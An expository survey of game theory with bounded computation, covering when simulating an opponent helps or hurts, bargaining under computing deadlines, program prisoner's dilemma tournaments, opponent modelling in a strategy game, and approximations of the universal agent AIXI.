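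### When being able to look is a disadvantage

In the password game, A suffers because B stays away. Being able to simulate can also hurt a player when the other still plays, as Kovařík and colleagues show with their commitment game. In this game, A chooses up or down, and B chooses left or right.

| | B: left | B: right |
|---|---|---|
| **A: up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A: down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, left is better for B whatever A does, so A plays down and gets 2, and B gets 1. If A can simulate B for free and B expects it to do so, B knows that A will respond to left with down, which gives B 1, and to right with up, which gives B 2. B therefore plays right, and A's payoff falls from 2 to 1.

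Being able to simulate B can still hurt A when simulating has a small price. At any price *c* below 2/3, the game has an equilibrium in which A simulates half the time and otherwise plays up, and B plays right with probability 1 − *c*/2. A gets 1 − *c*/2 on average and B gets 2. The original equilibrium still exists, so A loses only if B expects A to simulate.

The same thing happens in Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If A is going to predict B and respond sensibly, B can drive straight, and A has to swerve. Some decision theorists conclude that the player who decides without predicting the other has the advantage, and that an agent too weak to simulate its opponent may do better than a stronger one.

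Extra computing power can hurt A even though A could choose to use less of it. A gains from not looking only if B believes that A won't look. In the simulation game, B can't observe whether A looks, and once B has chosen, A has every reason to look if looking carries no penalty. To gain the advantage, A would have to give up the ability to look in a way that B can see. The advantage is also limited, because two drivers who both decide without looking will crash.

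The argument also doesn't apply to every game. In matching pennies or in war, knowing the enemy's move is useful. Even in Chicken, the effect depends on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. Kovařík and colleagues point out that games like Chicken have one equilibrium that favours A, one that favours B, and a third, worse for both, in which they randomise. Paying A to simulate removes both the equilibrium that favours A and the third one, so A is better off if the players would otherwise have randomised.

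### Bargaining while the clock runs

So far only A has had to make a decision about computing. In *Deliberation in Equilibrium*, Larson and Sandholm (2000) let both sides decide what to compute. Their example is two delivery companies that each plan routes for their own vehicles. They could save mileage by pooling their deliveries, but planning the joint routes is also a hard problem. Each company has *T* computing steps before a deadline and can spend each step on its own problem, the other's problem or the joint one. At the deadline one company, say A, makes a single offer to share the value of the joint plan it has computed. If B refuses, each company uses the plan it has made for itself.

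The model doesn't charge agents for computing but limits how much they can do, so a step used on one computation can't be used on another. An equilibrium has to specify what each agent computes as well as how it bargains. B can't make an offer, and A will offer no more than it needs to, so B should spend all its computing time improving its own plan and accept any offer at least as good as that plan.

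What A should do depends on how predictable the planning programs are. Suppose A knows that ten steps are enough to make the joint plan worth 90, A's own plan worth 36, or B's own plan worth 30 (these numbers are invented). A should spend all ten steps on the joint plan, offer B 30 and keep 60. A doesn't need to work on B's problem, because it already knows how good B's plan will be.

Now suppose B's plan will be worth 30 or 50 with equal probability, and A's own plan is worth 8 if A does no work on it. If A offers 50, it keeps 40 for certain. If it offers 30, it gets 60 if B accepts and 8 if B refuses, which is 34 on average. A could also spend two steps on B's problem first. If A learns from this which value B will reach, and the joint plan is then worth 84 instead of 90, A keeps either 54 or 34. That is 44 on average, which is more than the 40 it could get without working on B's problem.

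In Larson and Sandholm's calculation, A simulates B in the strict sense, since each step A spends on B's problem reproduces the corresponding step of B's own work. A doesn't have to finish, because even a partial run narrows down how good B's plan can be. Partly simulating an equally powerful opponent may therefore be worthwhile if the early steps are informative, though in matching pennies they usually aren't.

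If neither company knows which of them will make the offer, each has to prepare for both roles. Larson and Sandholm prove that in some of these games the only equilibrium is one in which the agents choose at random what to compute.

Their model also leaves planning time out of the agents' time budgets. The upper bound they give on the number of steps needed to find A's best plan grows exponentially with the square of *T*. With ten steps to divide and two possible results for each step on each problem, the bound is 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so finding the plan could take vastly longer than carrying it out.

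### Payoffs that shrink with running time

Instead of a deadline, Fortnow and Santhanam use a discount. In *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009), a payoff *u* that a player obtains after *t* computing steps is worth only

$$(1-\delta)^t\,u$$

where δ is a small constant. Fortnow had first used the idea for programs that read each other's code, with one discount rate for all players. A player may now compute for as long as it likes, but sooner or later further thought costs more than it can bring in. A thousand extra steps reduce the payoff by the same percentage whether the player takes them early or late. (The rule suits games without negative payoffs, since a player that expects a loss could reduce it by dawdling.)

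In matching pennies, suppose δ is one millionth and each player's payoff shrinks with its own running time. A guess takes almost no time and is worth 1/2, so a certain win after *t* steps is worth more only if *t* is below about 693,000. With a slowdown factor of 10, A should simulate B only if B runs for fewer than about 69,300 steps.

B can use this by calculating for slightly more than 69,300 steps in a way that A can't shorten. A then does better by guessing than by simulating B. The delay reduces B's payoff by about 7%, so B earns about 0.47 instead of the 0 it would get if A simulated it. Under these assumptions, B needs far less computation to protect itself than A needs to simulate B, because A takes ten steps to simulate each of B's.

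Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, let computation reduce a player's payoff in more general ways. Many standard results then fail, including the guarantee that a finite game has a Nash equilibrium. For example, take matching pennies, where A wins if both players show the same side, and suppose that tossing a coin lowers a program's payoff by 0.01 while always showing the same side doesn't lower it. If B tosses a fair coin, A wins half the time whatever it does, so it avoids the 0.01 loss by always showing heads. But then B should always show tails, A should switch to tails, and so on. If B's coin is biased, A again does better with a fixed side. Choosing programs at random doesn't help the players, because that choice is also a coin toss and must lower their payoffs too. The game does have an equilibrium if coin tosses don't lower payoffs, and Halpern and Pass give natural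 conditions under which games have equilibria even though computation affects payoffs.

They also use such costs to explain how people behave in games like rock-paper-scissors and the prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. In a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, the usual theory predicts that players will defect in every round, but people don't. If both players use tit-for-tat, then with the payoffs used earlier, a player could gain 1/4 by defecting in the last round, but it would have to count the rounds to know which one is last. If counting costs more than 1/4 in total, the player does better to keep cooperating.

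### Simulations that both players watch

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider two agents that watch the same simulation of their own encounter before they act. In a prisoner's dilemma, agents that have watched a single simulation still defect, because they know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do.

The result changes if each simulated agent also watches a simulation before acting, which creates a chain of simulations. To keep the chain finite, the device runs each further simulation only with probability *p*. An agent that is about to act has seen all the levels below it, but it can't tell whether there are any above. The probability that it is real is 1 − *p*.

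Suppose both agents cooperate as long as every simulation they have seen shows cooperation, and defect otherwise. An agent that defects gets 1 if it is real. If it is simulated, the agents above see the defection and defect as well, which leaves its real counterpart with 1/4. Cooperation is stable if

$$\tfrac34\;\ge\;(1-p)\cdot 1+p\cdot\tfrac14,\quad\text{which means}\quad p\ge\tfrac13.$$

This is the same limit as for programs that stop simulating each other at random, where the chance of stopping could be at most 2/3. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the arrangement is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The deepest simulation finishes first and corresponds to the first round, and the real encounter corresponds to the last. With *p* close enough to 1, the agents can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the worst the others could force on it. This includes unfair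 outcomes, such as one in which an agent must accept being cheated whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

The agents give up nothing for these simulations, because the device supplies the computing time. If two agents each think for a million steps and *p* = 1/3, the device runs half a simulation of the pair on average, which takes a million steps times the slowdown factor. If *p* = 0.99, it runs 99 simulations on average, which take 198 million steps times the slowdown factor.

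A strict limit on the device's budget is a more serious problem than the average amount of computation it uses. Suppose it can never run more than 50 levels. Agents that have seen 50 simulations know that they are real, so they defect. Agents that have seen 49 know that anyone above them will defect whatever they do, so they defect too, and the same reasoning applies at each level down to the deepest. Kovarik and colleagues show that a limited budget makes the arrangement equivalent to a game with a limited number of rounds, which rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The arrangement also requires that agents cannot tell a simulation from reality, which becomes harder to ensure as they become more capable.

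### Opponents with dice that A cannot predict

The 2023 model assumes that A can foresee even B's coin tosses. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. A then learns only the probability of each of B's possible actions, which makes simulation useless in the trust game.

Suppose B is a program that cooperates with probability *q*. Once A has paid for the simulation, the price no longer affects its decision, so A will trust B whenever 25*q* − 100(1 − *q*) is at least zero, which requires *q* to be at least 80%. B has no reason to be more reliable than that. But if B cooperates exactly 80% of the time, A gains nothing on average by trusting it and can't recover the price of the simulation. A therefore doesn't simulate, which leaves B with no reason to be reliable, so A walks out. Kovařík and colleagues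 prove that in every game where B sees A's action before choosing its own, this kind of simulation fails to produce an equilibrium that is better for both.

Simulation becomes useful again if A can trust B partially. In their version, the payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | A walks out | A trusts partially | A trusts fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B cooperates** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 20, 20 |
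| **B defects** | 0, 0 | −25, 25 | −100, 100 |

B now has to cooperate at least 75/85 (about 88%) of the time, because below that rate A prefers partial trust, which is worse for B. At 88%, full trust earns A about 5.9 on average, enough to make simulating worthwhile even though it reduces A's payoff by 2. In the resulting equilibrium, B submits the 88% program with probability 92% and a program that always defects with probability 8%. A simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise trusts B partially. A earns about 3.4 and B about 17.2, whereas both would earn nothing without simulation.

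Randomness that the simulator can't predict can also make simulation less harmful. In the password game, B can pick the password with a random number generator. A then learns from simulating B only that all passwords are equally likely, so B can safely join the business.

In this model, A pays a fixed price and learns the exact probabilities. A real simulator would have to estimate them from many runs and pay for each one. Economists have also studied other kinds of imperfect information that players can buy. In Eilon Solan and Leeat Yariv's 2004 model of espionage, for example, the buyer gets only an unreliable signal of what the other player has chosen.

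### When the price depends on the opponent

In all the games with a price *c*, the price is the same however long B thinks. When the price is computing time instead, A needs *s* steps to simulate each of B's steps, so B affects the price by deciding how long to think.

In the trust game, B wants A to be able to afford to simulate it. Suppose, with invented figures, that A loses 1 for every 10,000 of B's steps that it simulates. A simple investment program takes 50,000 steps, so simulating it costs A 5, and the program earns each side 25. A more thorough program would earn each side 40, but it takes 500,000 steps, so simulating it costs 50. By the same calculation as before, A would pay at most about 28.6 to check the thorough program, so A can't trust it and walks out. If A can see which program B submitted, B does better to submit the simple one. B then earns 25 and A earns 18.75.

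In matching pennies, B wants the opposite. It gains from any price above 1/2, and when both players have the same time budget, it can prevent A from predicting its move at all. Suppose two programs play rock-paper-scissors with 100 million steps each, full access to each other's code and no random numbers. Each designer can choose an arbitrary starting number and have the program apply a cryptographic hash function to it repeatedly until its time is nearly up. The program then divides the last result by three and uses the remainder to choose its move. As far as anyone knows, there is no shortcut to that result, so an opponent would have to compute the whole chain itself, would run out of time before finishing, and could do no better than guess.

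## Tournaments and experiments with agents that simulate opponents

In 2013, members of an internet forum held a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs could run each other's code but had only ten seconds to answer. One program waited nine seconds before nearly every move, so an opponent had time to run it once but not twice. Like the hash chain in rock-paper-scissors, the wait made the program slow to simulate.

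### A tournament in which random programs came first

Each of the tournament's 21 programs played one round against each of the others. A program received its opponent's source code, could run it against any program, and then had to cooperate or defect. The three highest-scoring programs, with 39, 38 and 36 points, ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. The winner defected with 80% probability, and the other two with 50%.

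Simulating a coin tosser can do more harm than good, because the copy's toss doesn't predict the real program's toss. Suppose A runs a copy of a fair coin tosser once and makes the same move. A's move is then also a fair coin toss, and with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, A earns 1/2 on average, compared with 5/8 if it defected without running the simulation.

But the leaders were also lucky. A participant later ran the whole tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores.

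| Program | Points in the tournament | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Random, defects 80% of the time (winner) | 39 | 34.95 |
| Fair coin | 38 | 32.03 |
| Fair coin | 36 | 32.48 |
| Meant to mimic its opponent, but always defected | 34 | 36.15 |
| Waits nine seconds, then defects | 33 | 37.08 |
| Always cooperates (three identical entries) | 24, 28, 26 | 26.12, 26.06, 26.10 |

The three identical cooperators differed by four points in the tournament, which gives a good idea of the noise, and by almost nothing in the reruns. On average in the reruns, the tournament winner came third, the coin tossers came sixth and seventh, and the program that waited nine seconds rose from joint seventh to first.

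The reruns don't isolate the effect of the delay. The program in second place had defected against everyone in the tournament, and another participant found that nearly all the programs that cooperated with it would also have cooperated with a plain defector. Defecting therefore scored well against these programs with or without a delay.

The results also depended on how well participants could program. One participant's entry crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself ran other programs. Another participant had hastily removed most of their entry's features because they didn't work on the organiser's system. Several participants had prepared for sophisticated opponents but instead faced programs that chose at random or always cooperated.

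### Timers and deliberate delays

The organiser had tried to make delaying tactics pointless by scoring any program that gave no answer within ten seconds as if it had cooperated, and its opponent as if the slow program had defected. If B defects, A gets 0 points for timing out instead of 1 for defecting, and B gets 1 point either way.

B still gains something, because the tournament ranked programs by score and A now has one point less. A participant noticed this before the deadline. The organiser replied that the effect would be small if enough people entered, which is reasonable, since each timeout takes one point from only one of B's 20 rivals.

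The slow program's author had this in mind. He expected any opponent that ran his program twice to discover that it defects and to defect in return. He would then get 1 point with or without the delay, but the delay would deprive the opponent of its point. This may have backfired in one game. A program that timed out against his had cooperated with the entry that always defected, so it might have cooperated with his program too if his had answered quickly.

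Even if A runs the copy of B at full speed, one run takes nine tenths of A's time budget. The delay doesn't reduce B's payoff, unlike in Fortnow and Santhanam's model, where payoffs shrink with running time.

Several entrants wrote programs that simulated the opponent in a separate thread (a part of a program that runs alongside the rest), stopped the simulation after a fixed time, and defected if it hadn't finished. This keeps the programs from timing out, but an unfinished simulation shows only that the opponent is slow.

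A could also tamper with the copy. The slow program did nothing during its nine seconds, so A could delete the command to wait and get the answer at once. The author had heard of this idea and added a check for it, but no participant used the trick. Before the tournament, participants discussed a more general version, in which A runs B on a simulated machine with a fast clock. If ten seconds on that clock pass in a tenth of a second, A can run B a hundred times. Neither trick works against a hash chain.

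Another participant had planned a program that would run forever if its opponent's code was very short. He reasoned that a short opponent was probably a test case inside someone else's simulation. The tactic would have wasted the simulator's time, but it would also have forfeited the rounds against the several short programs that had actually entered.

### Testing whether an opponent simulates

The forum user tetronian2 organised a second tournament in 2014 with different rules. Programs could run each other but not read each other's code, and had five seconds per round. They played matches of 100 rounds, so a program could punish a defection in a later round. After each stage the lower-scoring half dropped out, until one program remained or all the remaining programs tied. The organiser ran the tournament 1,000 times with the same 11 entries.

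Knowing whether an opponent simulated at all was useful in this tournament, because an opponent that looks ahead may punish a planned defection in advance, while one that doesn't can't anticipate it. One of the two joint winners tested for this by running a copy of its opponent, under a time limit, in a game against a program that never answers. A copy that tries to simulate that program gets stuck until the time runs out, so an opponent whose copy answers promptly probably doesn't simulate.

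This program looked a few rounds ahead for the most profitable moves against opponents that didn't simulate, and played tit-for-tat against the others. It also limited its own simulations to a few hundred milliseconds, so that opponents could finish running it. This is the opposite of the nine-second wait, and it makes sense for the same reason that a simple investment program can do better than a thorough one in the trust game. If B benefits when A can predict that B will cooperate, B should be quick to run.

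Whether a program benefits from being slow depends on what its opponents do when they run out of time to simulate it. One entry in 2014 allowed ten milliseconds for a simulation and cooperated in every round if that was too short. Against faster opponents it played tit-for-tat and then defected in the last round, so being slow helped its opponents. Two other entries defected when a simulation didn't finish, so being slow was a disadvantage against them.

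In 963 of the 1,000 runs, the same three programs reached the final, cooperated with each other and tied. In 32 runs a fourth program won alone by defecting near the end of its matches, and in the remaining five, two programs tied for first. The longest entry, which had almost 500 lines of code and used many simulations to sort its opponents into types, never survived the first stage. An entry that didn't simulate, and punished every departure from tit-for-tat, had the second-highest average score in that stage but never reached a final.

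Repeating the tournament 1,000 times removes much of the luck that affected the 2013 results, but it doesn't show how these programs would do against a different set of opponents. Most of them were deterministic, so the runs largely repeated the same games. Only three of the 11 didn't simulate, and the programmer whose entry tested for simulation thought plain tit-for-tat would have done about as well.

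The timers caused trouble. Before the deadline, a participant noticed that a joke program was beating one of the sample programs 500 points to 0. When one timed simulation ran inside another, the inner program could intercept the alarm meant for the outer one, so the outer simulation didn't stop when it should have. The participant suggested a fix but warned that some results could still depend on which alarm went off first. In the theory, an agent simply stops a copy after a given number of steps, but in practice this takes some care when the copy runs its own timers.

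The two tournaments, with 21 and 11 volunteers, are good evidence of which tactics people will think of under a deadline and whether those tactics can be made to work, but poor evidence of which tactic is best. Commenters suggested running many generations, with successful programs making up more of the field each time, so that programs would have to do well against other successful programs.

### What a model of the opponent is worth in a strategy game

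In *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, Goodman and Lucas (2020) ran a controlled experiment that changed only the model of the opponent. They used Ground War, a simple strategy game in which two armies fight over a network of positions in continuous time. They started from the trade-off between modelling the opponent and choosing one's own action.

They tested two planning methods. Monte Carlo tree search simulates possible continuations of the game and runs more of them for moves that have scored well so far. The evolutionary planner keeps a single plan of up to four actions, changes it at random, and adopts the new version if it scores better in a simulation. Each method could simulate 50 continuations per decision.

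Without a model of the opponent, the planner assumes that the opponent gives no new orders. Under this assumption, the evolutionary planner took 0.8 milliseconds per decision and tree search took 1.6. Adding a model roughly doubled both times, mostly because the game program recalculates the position after every event, and a simulated opponent that gives orders causes more events. Running the opponent's rules added very little, since they take less than a thousandth of a millisecond to choose a move.

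The opponents followed hand-written rules. Two of them, which Goodman and Lucas call H0 and H3, differ mainly in how cautious they are. H0 attacks when it outnumbers the enemy three to one, and H3 waits until it has ten times as many troops. The table shows how often each planner won. The last column gives its average win rate against 13 opponents, including versions of the same planner with other models.

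| Planner | Model of the opponent | Wins against H0 | Wins against H3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | none | 62.8% | 53.2% | 57.0% |
| Evolutionary | H0 | 65.4% | 48.0% | 51.7% |
| Evolutionary | H3 | 55.0% | 57.0% | 53.9% |
| Tree search | none | 53.4% | 49.6% | 53.4% |
| Tree search | H0 | 63.4% | 51.8% | 51.6% |
| Tree search | H3 | 52.2% | 56.6% | 51.3% |
| Tree search | another tree search | 54.0% | 49.0% | 54.5% |

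Each pair of players met 500 times, so differences of three or four points between single entries could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is clearer. Both planners do better with a correct model of the opponent, and tree search gains up to ten points. The evolutionary planner loses five to eight points when the model is wrong, while tree search is little affected.

In a larger experiment, Goodman and Lucas varied the model in small steps and played 2,000 games at each setting. Using H3 as its model helped the evolutionary planner only if the real opponent attacked at odds of nine or ten to one. At lower odds, the planner did better by assuming that the enemy would do nothing. Tree search almost always did better with a model of these rule-based opponents, even a fairly inaccurate one.

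One possible reason is that the evolutionary planner relies more on predictions further into the future. It treats all four actions of its plan equally, whereas tree search uses most of its simulations on the first action. Goodman and Lucas therefore repeated the test with one-action plans. A bad model then did less harm, but performance still fell steeply as the model became less accurate, so the longer plans can explain only part of the difference.

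The experiment doesn't fully settle how an agent should divide its time, because each planner got 50 continuations with or without a model, and a planner with a model could take twice as long without penalty. In the time the evolutionary planner needed for 50 continuations with a model, it could have tried about 100 without one. The conclusion for this planner still holds, since it did better on average without a model and took half the time. For tree search, counting the extra time might cancel some of the gains in the table.

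H0 and H3 were also far from equal to the planners, since they took about a thousandth of the time to decide. The games between versions of the same planner come closer to a contest of equals. In those games, the evolutionary planner without a model beat every version that had one, winning 54% to 59% of the games with half as much time. The other versions modeled their opponent as following simple rules, but it was a planner, so a correct model would have had to include its search for a plan.

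The last row of the table shows a way to model an equally powerful opponent with less computation. The tree search builds a second tree for the opponent and extends both trees in the same 50 continuations, so it doesn't have to run the opponent's whole search inside its own. This version had the best average of all the tree searches, but it won only 52.2% of its games against tree search without a model, which could be due to chance.

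### A Monte Carlo approximation of AIXI

Hutter had hoped that someone might get AIXI*tl* to work in toy environments such as the prisoner's dilemma. The first practical agent based on AIXI instead replaced the two parts that make AIXI impossible to run: its mixture of all computable environments and its search through all possible futures. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) and the longer *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) describe this agent.

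The new mixture contains only prediction suffix trees. Such a tree predicts the next bit of a percept from the most recent bits of the history, and how many bits it uses depends on what those bits are. For example, it might use only the last bit if that was 1, and the last three bits otherwise. In each situation, the agent estimates the probability of a 1 from how often a 1 came next in that situation before. Simpler trees get more weight, as shorter programs do in AIXI.

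The number of trees grows extremely quickly with the number of bits they can look back, from 5 trees for two bits to 26 for three, 677 for four and 458,330 for five. AIXI*tl* would run each tree separately. But the trees overlap so much that a method called context tree weighting can compute the prediction of the whole mixture exactly, updating only about one node for each bit it looks back.

For planning, the agent uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search and samples futures from its mixture. The time for one simulated future is proportional to

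$$D \cdot m \cdot \log(|O|\,|R|)$$

where *D* is the number of bits the trees may look back, *m* is the number of cycles in the simulated future, and |*O*| and |*R*| are the numbers of possible observations and rewards. In matching pennies, one bit is enough for a percept, because the reward reveals the other player's side. With *D* = 20 and *m* = 10, a simulated future takes about 200 updates, and the agent needs about 200 more to restore its trees afterwards. If we count an update as one step, a budget of a million steps covers about 2,500 simulated futures. These figures for matching pennies are an illustration and leave out constant factors.

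The time per cycle doesn't depend on how long the agent has been playing, so the agent can run for millions of cycles without slowing down. The time also doesn't depend on how long the opponent thinks, because the agent predicts its opponent by sampling futures from its own statistics, without running the opponent's program. This speed doesn't guarantee that the predictions are accurate.

The agent faced nine test problems, three of them games against an opponent: tic-tac-toe against a player that moves at random, rock-paper-scissors against a biased player, and Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker. The others included mazes and a simplified Pacman. The best policy for such problems isn't hard to compute if one knows the rules and the probabilities, but the agent had to learn them while playing.

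An agent can gain from planning as well as prediction when it faces a biased opponent. Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock again after winning with rock, and otherwise chooses at random. An agent that has learned this should play paper after such a win and scissors in all other rounds, so that the opponent wins with rock as often as possible. If a win counts 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the agent then scores 1/4 per round on average. For an agent that plans only one round ahead, all moves in those other rounds are equally good. If it chooses among them at random, it averages only 1/10.

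The theoretical guarantees explain why an opponent as capable as the agent would be much harder to play against. They cover only environments in which the next percept depends on the last *n* cycles, with fixed probabilities. In such an environment, the average squared error of the agent's value estimates goes to zero. If the agent can also recover from any mistake, there are good reasons, though no complete proof, to expect its average reward to approach the best possible.

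A rival that runs the same algorithm doesn't fit this description, because it keeps learning. After the same ten rounds of play, it might choose heads in round 100 and tails in round 10,000 because its statistics have changed. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* states that the approach largely preserves AIXI's generality. This seems overstated when the environment includes other learners, because the restriction that makes the agent fast also removes agents like itself from its hypothesis class.

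A more recent agent does without a model of the environment altogether. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, present AIQI, which predicts how much reward will follow each of its possible actions:

$$\hat Q(h,a)=\sum_{z} z\,\psi(z\mid h,a)$$

Here *h* is the history, *a* is an action, and ψ is the probability the agent gives to *z*, a possible total of discounted rewards over the next *H* cycles, rounded down to one of a fixed number of levels. AIQI usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. It learns from past totals, but the total for an action is known only *H* cycles later. It therefore keeps several predictors and uses them in turn, so that each has the totals it needs by its turn.

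In matching pennies, AIQI needs only two predictions per round, one for heads and one for tails, instead of sampling thousands of futures. The opponent's behaviour affects these predictions only through the rewards. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's performance eventually comes within any chosen ε of the best possible if its predictors contain a grain of truth. Their technique also removes the unproven condition from the corresponding result for Self-AIXI. However, they use a reflective oracle to meet the grain of truth requirement, so the theorem gives no time bound for playing against an equal.

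### A language model that forecasts and chooses separately

Recent work on AI models separates predicting an opponent's action from choosing a reply. In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that reads a description of a decision and returns a probability for each option without writing out any reasoning. They gave it 210 random games with three actions per player and told it that its opponent was rational. The games required between zero and three steps of reasoning about the opponent.

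The number of steps had no detectable effect on how often Jev chose the best action. Jev chose correctly in 77% to 93% of games when the best action also had the highest average payoff over all the opponent's moves. Otherwise, Jev did no better than chance, at 28% to 37%, and mostly chose the action with the highest average payoff.

In one game, Jev's bottom action had an average payoff of 77.7 and its middle action 46.3. But the opponent had one move that was best for the opponent whatever Jev did, and against that move the middle action had a payoff of 83 and the bottom action 62. Jev gave the bottom action a probability of 79%. When the description included the opponent's move, Jev gave the middle action a probability of 96%.

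When asked in a separate call what the opponent would play, Jev was right 90% of the time, but this ability hardly affected its own choices. When Yang and colleagues added Jev's forecast to the game description before asking it to choose, its accuracy in the misleading games rose from 33% to 94%. The second call was therefore worthwhile, but it had no deadline or charge. The forecasts were also easy, since Jev mostly got them right by picking the move with the highest average payoff for the opponent. Predicting a program that runs for as long as the predictor does would be a very different task.

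### Two universal agents with equal budgets

In both the tournaments and the theory, a deadline can reward a program for being slow to simulate. The evidence from 2013 shows only that someone thought of the tactic, that it caused at least one timeout, and that a program using it could still score well. The theoretical prediction follows from simple arithmetic, and conditions in that tournament were ideal for it because payoffs didn't depend on running time and almost every program did better if its opponent failed to foresee a defection.

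None of these tests put two universal agents with the same time budget against each other. The obvious candidates would be two copies of the Monte Carlo agent, A and B. Suppose each has a million computation steps per round and uses them to simulate 2,500 futures of ten rounds each. If A replaced its statistics about B with a faithful copy of B, it would have to run B's whole decision procedure in every simulated round. Those 25,000 runs would take 25,000 times A's budget, even if simulating B added no overhead.

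An experiment could vary how A divides its steps among a partial run of B, statistics about B's past moves, and its own planning. In matching pennies, the partial run should be useless until A has enough steps to finish it, while the statistics should help as long as B has some bias that A can learn. The outcome is harder to predict if B is learning about A at the same time. The guarantees for the Monte Carlo agent don't apply then, and the theorems about agents that can learn to predict each other assume an oracle that takes no time to answer.
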